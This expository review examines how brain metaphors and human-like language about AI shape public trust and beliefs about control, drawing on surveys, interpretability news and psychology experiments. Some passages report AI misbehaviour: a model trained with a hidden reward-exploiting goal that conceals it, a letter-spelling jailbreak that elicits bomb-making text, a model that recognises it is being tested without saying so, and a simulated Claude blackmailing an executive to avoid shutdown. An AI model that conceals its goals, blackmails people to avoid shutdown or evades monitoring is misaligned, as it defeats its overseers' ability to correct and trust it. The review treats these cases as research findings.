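After giving their metaphor, participants answered questions about trust and adoption. For trust, they rated on a five-point scale whether AI produces accurate output, has a positive effect on most people and is safe and secure to use. For adoption, they rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to rely on AI's information, depend on its decisions and share their data and feelings with it.

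The researchers then used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with an outcome while holding the other factors constant. People who compared AI to a brain scored 0.15 higher on trust and 0.23 higher on adoption. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

| Metaphor | Trust | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| God | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Tool | +0.01 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
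| Search engine | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Thief | −0.60 | −0.69 |

The difference in trust was far larger between the least and most frequent users of AI tools, at 1.54. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and AI use together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI sound raised it to 21%.

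People who chose "brain" trusted AI slightly more, which fits the idea that a brain is familiar and reassuring. If the word mainly suggested a machine with a will of its own, one would expect them to trust AI less. But none of the questions covered whether people could switch AI off, whether it deserves moral concern or who should pay for its mistakes. The item on safety comes closest, but a person can think a chatbot is safe to use and still doubt that anyone could control a more powerful system.

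### More human-like, but no more brain-like

Over the survey period, the share of answers that AnthroScore rated as human-like rose by 34%. This appears to be a relative increase, such as from 20% to about 27%. The warmth of the answers rose by 41%, while their competence fell by 8%. The researchers measured both by how close an answer's meaning was to words such as "friendly" or "capable". Angela Lee, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (2025) that people were starting to see AI less as powerful "computers" and more as friendly "assistants".

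Comparisons with brains did not drive this change. Teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot and god became more common as metaphors, while computer, search engine and synthesizer became less common. "Brain" tended downwards, with a correlation of −0.48 between its frequency and time. With only a dozen or so monthly figures, a correlation must reach nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the result is consistent with either a modest decline or no change. The survey shows no sign of an increase. Citing the 34% as proof that the public increasingly sees AI as a brain confuses human-like language with brain metaphors.

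In 2026, *Communications Psychology* published a version of the study under a new title, *Metaphors of AI indicate that people increasingly perceive AI as warm and human-like*. The new title refers to the trend over time instead of thieves, which better reflects what the study found. The main results seem to have stayed the same. The review *Human 2.0?*, which cites the journal version, reports the link with trust and willingness to use AI and the finding that women, older adults and people of colour were more likely to describe AI in human-like terms.

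### Whether the news puts the brain in people's heads

Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants what news they read or watched, so their survey can't test whether people call AI a brain because the news does. They also state that their data, which came from different people each month, do not support causal conclusions about how metaphors affect behaviour.

Several other explanations fit the same numbers. Trust may produce the metaphor, if people who already admire AI choose a flattering comparison. Using a chatbot daily may lead people both to trust it and to find it brain-like. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the questions may also have played a part, because participants rated AI's accuracy right after writing what it is like.

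People also have more to go on than newspaper readers did in 1946. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Pew asked for a technology, not a comparison, so its figures don't show how many people would now compare AI to a brain. They do show that many Americans now connect AI with a product they can try themselves, which makes the press one influence among several.

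To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to choose the words people read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this for human-like language in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*.

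## News reports of researchers looking inside a model's "brain"

Rosenblatt himself made the brain comparison that appeared in the 1958 headlines, and much of the brain language in the news still comes from scientists. Many current examples come from interpretability researchers, who talk of neurons and circuits and sometimes compare their tools to brain scanners. News stories about their work use brain metaphors and also describe models in human terms. We can tell from the stories which conclusions about control a reader could draw, but not how many readers draw them.

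### From the paper to the headline

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published a paper about the inner workings of one of its Claude models and a post explaining the paper to the public. Fortune reported the news the same day.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes from a prompt to an answer. They considered its neurons hard to study directly because most seemed to do several unrelated jobs, so they trained a "replacement model" to imitate the original using 30 million units called features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others. Because the graph described the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by altering the activity inside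 Claude itself.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they added the feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Intervening at other points in the text had no such effect.

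This is good evidence that the model chose a rhyme in advance for that poem. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the replacement model missed some, or Claude doesn't always plan. Across all types of prompts, the method gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and the examples they published are the successes.

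The brain metaphors were already in the paper. Lindsey and colleagues compared their maps to a neuroscientist's "wiring diagram" of the brain and described steps that the model takes "in its head". They put that phrase in quotation marks and explained in a note that it meant the calculations behind each word, not reasoning that the model writes out. They also warned against taking their comparison of features to living cells too literally, because features, unlike cells, have no settled definition.

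Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used looser language. Anthropic put "thoughts" in the title and wrote that Claude "thinks of possible rhyming words in advance", this time without quotation marks around the verb. It also wrote that the rabbit experiment was inspired by neuroscientists who alter activity in parts of the brain with electrical or magnetic currents. It admitted that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. But it left out the two most useful numbers, the quarter of prompts and the half of poems, so its statement that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" is broader than the paper's result.

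The headline of Kahn (2025), *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, no longer mentioned the brain. Kahn reported that the researchers said they had made a "fundamental breakthrough". They may have used the word "breakthrough" with reporters, but the company's post had claimed only "significant progress". The paper also used "black box", a standard name for a system whose workings nobody can see, but the headline made the achievement sound larger than the paper did.

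### The MRI scan

The brain metaphor appeared again a month later in an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a passage that Reece (2025) reproduced on a personal blog, Amodei admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He described the field's goal as the equivalent of a very precise MRI for AI models.

The instrument he described did not exist. ZME Science, a popular science site, conveyed this fairly in its headline, which said that nobody knows how AI works and that Anthropic wants to build an MRI to find out. The newsletter AiNews illustrated its story, *Anthropic CEO*, with a picture made by ChatGPT that showed the scanner already in use. A glowing digital brain sat inside a transparent scanner, with some regions lit up and screens displaying labelled features. Hospitals also use MRI on other parts of the body, such as knees, but the picture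 made the comparison to a brain explicit.

| Text | Brain metaphors | Human-like language | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by Lindsey and colleagues | "Wiring diagram" of the brain, "in its head" | Planning, reasoning | Microscope, cells, black box |
| Anthropic's post | "In its head", comparison with brain stimulation | "Thoughts", "thinks", planning | "AI microscope", "AI biology" |
| Kahn's headline | None | None | Black box |
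| Headline in ZME Science | MRI | None | None |
| Picture in *Anthropic CEO* | Glowing brain in a scanner | None | Circuits |

### Two opposite conclusions about control

Someone who reads that nobody understands AI may conclude that nobody can control it, reasoning that if the makers of a digital brain don't know how it works, they can't predict what it will do or correct it when it goes wrong. Amodei gave this worry some support when he wrote that alarmed members of the public "are right to be concerned".

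The inference doesn't follow, because control doesn't require complete understanding. A company can retrain a model, limit its access or shut down the computers it runs on without knowing what a single neuron does. Ignorance is more dangerous when people have to notice a problem before they would stop the system.

Another reader of the same story may notice the scanner and feel reassured, thinking that researchers who can see a model's thoughts can catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. Amodei encouraged this hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability* by suggesting that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into producing output its developer has forbidden.

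Anthropic's post contains evidence for this view. In a separate experiment, researchers had trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the programs that scored its answers. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers used their tools to find features that represented it.

The post also describes a jailbreak in which the prompt made the model spell out "bomb" from the first letters of other words, and the model then began to write bomb-making instructions. Internal activity linked to dangerous requests had appeared well before the model refused, but other features, which favour finishing a grammatical sentence, kept the text going. A scanner would have caught this warning sign in time, but preventing the harm would also have taken a mechanism to stop the output.

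### What researchers could read by late 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the assumption behind replacement models. Researchers had long believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts packs unrelated ones into the same neuron. The classic example was a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that he and others had misread such cases. He now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review story.

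Cammarata's essay contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the share of neurons with one main job depends on what counts as a single job.

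高 (2026) merged the two results in a Chinese headline, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which said that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The 99% applies to one layer of an image model, though a reader would take the headline to be about chatbots. The summary under the headline said that Cammarata had understood AI's 脑回路, literally "brain circuits", a colloquial expression for someone's way of thinking.

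MIT Technology Review treated the reassuring conclusion more carefully, reporting a debate about whether models may be easier to understand and therefore to monitor and control. It also quoted sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

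Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, by keeping the most active neurons, setting the rest to zero and checking how much worse the predictions became. The models' loss, a measure of prediction error, could rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even someone with a perfect description of each neuron would struggle to follow how 286,000 of them work together to produce one token.

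The group took its 2.9% limit from Goodfire's own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable, but the sparsity figures come from a single model. Inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

Independent support for that claim came from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it contributes "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

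Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped to explain why "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, often fails. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These findings give some support to both readers, since developers had less control than they thought, but looking inside the model helped to reveal this.

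By then Anthropic's own team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely, towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Jack Lindsey, the first-named researcher on the 2025 paper, explained the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons was a growing need to look inside models. Developers often monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

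The most direct response so far is a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to put the activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. A more accurate reconstruction means the words contain more information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this.

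That comes close to the popular idea of reading a machine's mind. But the training rewards good reconstructions and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. People who think the tools are finished are therefore too confident, though two years of progress have also made it wrong to think of models as completely opaque.

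### How well the neuroscience comparison fits

The best argument for the metaphor is that some of the methods resemble those of neuroscience. Neuroscientists stimulate a patch of cortex to test whether it causes a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues used the same logic on a model. When they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it named Sacramento instead of Austin as the state capital. Cammarata's search for what makes a neuron respond is also similar to the way scientists study single cells in the visual system. Calling this work "AI neuroscience" tells a reader more than "opening the black box", because it suggests experiments and partial results.

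The MRI comparison is weaker. A scanner helps doctors because they can't otherwise see inside a living body, whereas developers can already read every number in their own model. Developers can also copy the model, run it again on the same prompt and change any connection, and doctors can't do these things with a patient. The developers' problem is working out what the numbers represent. The metaphor therefore makes models seem harder to see inside than they are, and suggests that a sharper picture would be enough to understand them.

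A survey experiment could test whether the wording affects readers by describing the rabbit finding to some as a brain scan and to others as a change to some of the program's calculations. It would need to ask separately whether engineers could detect a dangerous plan in such a system and whether they could stop it, because the idea of a scan could make readers more confident about detection while the idea of a brain made them less confident about control.

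## Experiments on neuroscience wording and on metaphor

More than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, psychologists tested the appeal of brain vocabulary in texts about human psychology. Others tested whether a single metaphor could change opinions about crime. Neither group studied brain metaphors or human-like language for AI, since the first used texts that mention real brains and the second used metaphors unrelated to brains. Their experiments still provide the best-tested reasons to expect that wording might matter.

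### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations for 18 findings from psychology. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, and the bad one only restated the finding. A second version of each explanation added that brain scans traced the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which names a place in the brain but doesn't explain why the curse happens.

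Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. In it, 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying they found good and bad explanations, with and without added neuroscience, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations, which averaged 0.88 against −0.28 for the bad ones. The added neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

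Later researchers have mostly found the same effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the test of bad explanations five times with 797 people recruited online. The version with neuroscience scored higher every time, and four of the five differences were statistically significant. Across these five tests and the original study, the pooled gain was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

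Väth and colleagues got more mixed results. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The brain scans lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's (−0.04 to 0.07). In an online study with 430 people and all 18 findings, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. Ratings varied between the 18 findings about as much as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that uses a single text can easily mislead.

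*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, found that adding neuroscience had a mild but reliable effect that varied a lot between experiments. The effect was stronger for text than for pictures, and stronger when the same person saw material with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was. The weaker results are the better guide to news about AI, because a newspaper reader sees only one version of a story, and beliefs about control or liability are more like verdicts than like satisfaction.

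### Pictures of brains

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007) reports three experiments on brain images. In the first, 156 students read three invented news articles, one of which concluded that watching television improves maths skills because both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with neither. They rated the reasoning highest when the article had a brain image. In the second, 128 students rated articles with a brain image slightly higher than articles with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. That difference would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

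The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Among the 108 students, those whose article included a picture of a brain agreed more that brain imaging can work as a lie detector, by 0.40 standard deviations. But an experiment with about 54 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or more, so studies of this size tend to reach significance only when chance has inflated the effect.

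Michael and colleagues repeated McCabe and Castel's third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total, and the brain image made a statistically significant difference in only one of the ten. In the combined data from both studies, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original experiment. An effect of 0.07 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a single experiment would need well over 1,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

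Michael and colleagues suggest that words about the brain work better than pictures of it because an article's neuroscience may already have swayed its readers, leaving the picture little to add. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) describes an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues that fits this idea. Readers preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience text, and adding an image made no further difference. A commentary published by the American radio station KNKX (2013) suggests that images may still sway people when they stand out and readers have little else to judge by.

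All these pictures illustrated research on real brains, so a picture of a brain above a story about a chatbot could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Neuroscience or any lower-level science

People may like neuroscience in a psychological explanation for the same reason that they might like chemistry in a biological one. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor tested explanations from several sciences and found that readers preferred those that mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, even when this information was irrelevant. Ammerman, writing for the University of Pennsylvania, describes this as a preference for details from more reductive fields, which explain things through their components.

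*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) reviews several other features that make explanations more appealing than they deserve. People prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or give a phenomenon an empty label. The neuroscience effect persists when researchers control for length, so length does not account for it.

Readers' existing views also affect how they judge neuroscience research. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants considered the study sound when its result agreed with their views and criticised the same study when it did not. These opposite reactions can cancel out when averaged across readers.

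### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy opinions comes from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on it. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined a beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

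They then gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and half that it was a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, with yearly crimes rising from 46,177 to more than 55,000. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest proposed reforms such as better schools or more jobs. Only 3% said the metaphor influenced their answer, while most pointed to the statistics.

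Two further experiments suggest how the effect works. When people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, their answers did not depend on which word they had seen, so the word alone was not enough. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report, although it was then freshest in memory. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people understand what follows. For example, the statement that a city's "defense systems have weakened" means something different when the threat is described as a disease.

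They also claimed that the metaphors moved opinion more than party loyalty did, by 18 to 22 percentage points compared with 8 or 9. That comparison favoured the metaphors because the first figure came from only the two online experiments where the metaphors had an effect, while the second averaged all four. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) found that the metaphor still mattered when people chose from a list of policies.

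### The failed replication and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning*, noted that the original experiments had no neutral version and did not record what people thought beforehand. The rest of the crime report also contained phrases, such as "regain its strength", that could have reinforced either metaphor. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and wrote another set of texts without those phrases. In two of their four experiments, they asked people to rank the policies both before and after reading.

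There was no framing effect in any of the four experiments, which involved 253 Dutch and 1,537 American participants. The largest had 1,026 people, enough to detect a small effect. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the average score was 1.05 when the text called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called crime a virus and 1.10 when it called crime a problem. Reading about crime did change opinions. In the first American experiment, support for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people read.

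In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Americans had rated it closer to enforcement in 2011 (59 on a scale of 0 to 100) but closer to reform by 2014 (37). When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it and pooled part of Steen and colleagues' data with a new sample, 34.0% of people who had read about a beast chose enforcement, against 29.6% of those who had read about a virus. They had good reason to update the classification, but the result is fragile because the same data showed the opposite pattern under the old one.

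Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test that offered only two policies, street patrols or education. Among people who read that crime was a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read that it was a virus. The researchers called the effect significant because 54.4% of all answers matched the metaphor, more than chance would predict. Comparing the two groups directly gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 16 percentage points for the difference, which includes zero. In the same experiment, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, almost three times the difference between the two metaphor groups.

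| Experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky | Answers analysed | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, vivid metaphor | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word at the start | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, synonym task only | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 2011, choosing what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, choosing what to investigate, metaphor at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
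| 2015, reclassified and pooled with data from Steen and colleagues | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| 2015, two policies | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% |

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported that they replicated the crime metaphor's effect with 115 people. But their result was significant only with a one-sided test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of policy equally. So the effect is probably real but much smaller than the first experiments suggested.

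Research on other topics also points to a small effect. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, pooled earlier experiments and found that using a metaphor instead of literal wording had an average correlation of 0.07 with attitude change. With two equal groups, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, when a single new metaphor described a familiar subject early in the message. Studies from 2001 to 2015 had an average correlation of 0.09.

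Metaphors may change how serious a problem seems without changing what people want done about it. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* describes two experiments in which texts called loan fraud an enemy, a virus or an issue. In the second, calling fraud an enemy made it seem more severe than calling it an issue did, but only to people who had never experienced fraud. Support for policies against fraud did not change.

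### What carries over to AI

Participants in these experiments judged explanations and articles, or said what a city should do about crime. None were asked whether a machine can be controlled, whether it has feelings or who should answer for its harms. Someone could find an article about a model's neurons satisfying and still believe that engineers can switch the model off.

The closest evidence is about how neuroscience affects judgments of human responsibility. Michael and colleagues cite a mock trial in which written evidence from brain scans led to more guilty verdicts, and other studies in which brain images had little or no influence of their own on jurors. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that neuroscience had only a modest effect on how much free will people attributed to someone with an addiction. Calling addiction a brain disease might lead people to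 hold a person less responsible, because it makes the person's behavior seem mechanical rather than chosen. Calling an AI system a brain would have to have the opposite effect and make a mechanism seem able to choose.

If Hopkins and colleagues are right that people like any lower-level detail, words such as "weights" and "matrix" might impress readers of AI news as much as "neurons" does. An experiment that compares a text about neurons with a plain one can't show whether readers respond to the brain words or to the technical detail, so it needs a third text that is equally technical but contains no brain words.

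The crime experiments suggest that a brain metaphor should matter more in a headline than near the end of an article. But the brain metaphor may have a weaker effect than the crime metaphors did, because people agreed on what to do about a beast and a brain suggests no such obvious response. Newspapers have also called computers brains since 1946, and Sopory and Dillard found the largest effects for new metaphors.

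Steen and colleagues' result suggests that any article about AI risk might raise concern, however it describes the system. Researchers can check for this by asking participants for their views before they read, or by including a group that reads nothing. They also need to know how participants understand the answer options. For example, one participant could see a rule that a person must approve every action of an AI system as proof that people are in control, while another could see it as an admission that the system is dangerous.

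If brain wording has about the same effect as the average metaphor in Sopory and Dillard's analysis, an experiment would need about 800 people in each group to detect it reliably.

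## A 2026 experiment on loss of control and confidence in safety testing

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a survey experiment to study beliefs about AI risk. They asked 815 Americans about loss of control, responsibility for harm and safety testing, but not about moral status. They varied human-like language in general, not brain metaphors.

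### Five packets of articles

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI, read three shortened articles totaling seven or eight pages, and answered a second set of questions. They took a short comprehension test after each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right.

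Two packets explained large language models, using a web explainer, a magazine feature and OpenAI's announcement of its model o1-preview. Two others explained recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. For each topic, the researchers edited the same articles into a human-like and a neutral version. In the neutral version, they replaced verbs associated with people, such as "thinks", or rewrote sentences to describe people using the AI as a tool. For example, the human-like packet on language models states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the neutral packet has "the mechanisms behind them".

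After exclusions, 175 people had read the human-like packet on language models and 162 the neutral one. For recommendation systems, 191 had read the human-like packet and 190 the neutral one. Another 97 people had read a fifth packet, on the dangers of AI, which the researchers did not reword. It combined a white paper on catastrophic risks, a news report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down.

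The experiment measured 13 outcomes. For the three on responsibility, participants read short stories about harm, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from most to least responsible. For loss of control, they rated their agreement with statements, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. For safety testing, they judged how far tests can prevent hacking, false statements or harm. Seven outcomes concerned whether AI will replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company, and one its overall effect on society.

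### What the danger packet changed

The danger packet was a check on the method. If even an alarming text did not change anyone's answers, a null result for the subtler edits would be weak evidence that they had no effect.

On a five-point scale, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. Confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 36.87. For loss of control, the Bayes factor was 0.68, which is too close to 1 to favour either a change or no change.

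That is an odd result for a text about AI systems that evade shutdown, but a change in the questions probably explains it. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. The first set was mild, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. The second was harsher, and agreement fell in all five groups. Every group answered the same two sets, so comparing the groups is more informative than looking at the change within one. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among readers of the danger packet and by an average of about 0.55 among everyone else. The gap of about 0.4 points is more than four standard errors, so the danger packet probably made people more worried about losing control than the other packets did. The gap is about half as large when the danger packet is compared with the language-model packets alone.

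### Human-like against neutral wording

The main comparison was between the human-like and neutral versions. The table gives Bayes factors in favour of no effect of wording. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

| Outcome | Both topics pooled | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
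| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Loss of control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| AI as good as doctors | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference for AI over doctors | 6.2 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| AI as good as teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Preference for AI over teachers | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| AI replacing experts | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| AI replacing human company | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
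| All replacement questions together | 9.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Confidence in safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Effect on society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

With both topics pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on every outcome except whether AI will match human teachers, where it was inconclusive. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 outcomes, and loss of control and the AI system's responsibility were among the outcomes where it was inconclusive. Those two outcomes are the most relevant to whether a chatbot's makers can control it and who should answer for it.

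Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in these descriptions. Reading that a model thinks did not make people more likely to describe a chatbot in such terms. For the packets on language models, the Bayes factor was 18 in favour of no difference. Readers of the danger packet used more human-like phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

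### How much the null result rules out

By the rule of thumb for a study's smallest detectable effect, the pooled comparison, with 366 readers of human-like text and 352 of neutral text, could reliably detect a difference of

2.8 × √(1/366 + 1/352) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations.

For language models alone, with groups of 175 and 162 readers, the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect is 0.31. The average metaphor in Sopory and Dillard's analysis had an effect of about 0.14, which either comparison would usually miss.

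For their Bayes factors, Hou and colleagues assumed that plausible effects had a standard deviation of one-eighth of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. This implies a 42% chance that wording would shift answers by more than 0.40 points, the largest shift that the danger packet produced on any five-point scale. Changing a few verbs is unlikely to shift answers more than a packet about blackmail and nuclear weapons did. The data are therefore strong evidence against large effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

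The researchers tested this by halving the expected size. They describe the results as generally consistent, and most outcomes still favoured no effect. But for language models, only two of the 13 factors remained above 3, and the factor for loss of control dropped to 1.09, which is almost no evidence either way.

The pooled result for loss of control also combines small differences in opposite directions. Among readers of the language-model packets, agreement that people might lose control fell by 0.29 points after human-like wording and by 0.41 after neutral wording, so human-like wording left them slightly more worried than neutral wording did. Among readers of the recommendation-system packets, agreement fell by 0.75 points after human-like wording and by 0.69 after neutral wording, so human-like wording left them slightly less worried. When the two groups are averaged, the difference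 between the wordings is only 0.03 points.

The difference of 0.12 points for language models is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.27, so it includes both no effect and an effect larger than most metaphors have. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points after reading about language models and 0.72 after reading about recommendation systems, so the difference between topics was about three times as large as the 0.12-point difference.

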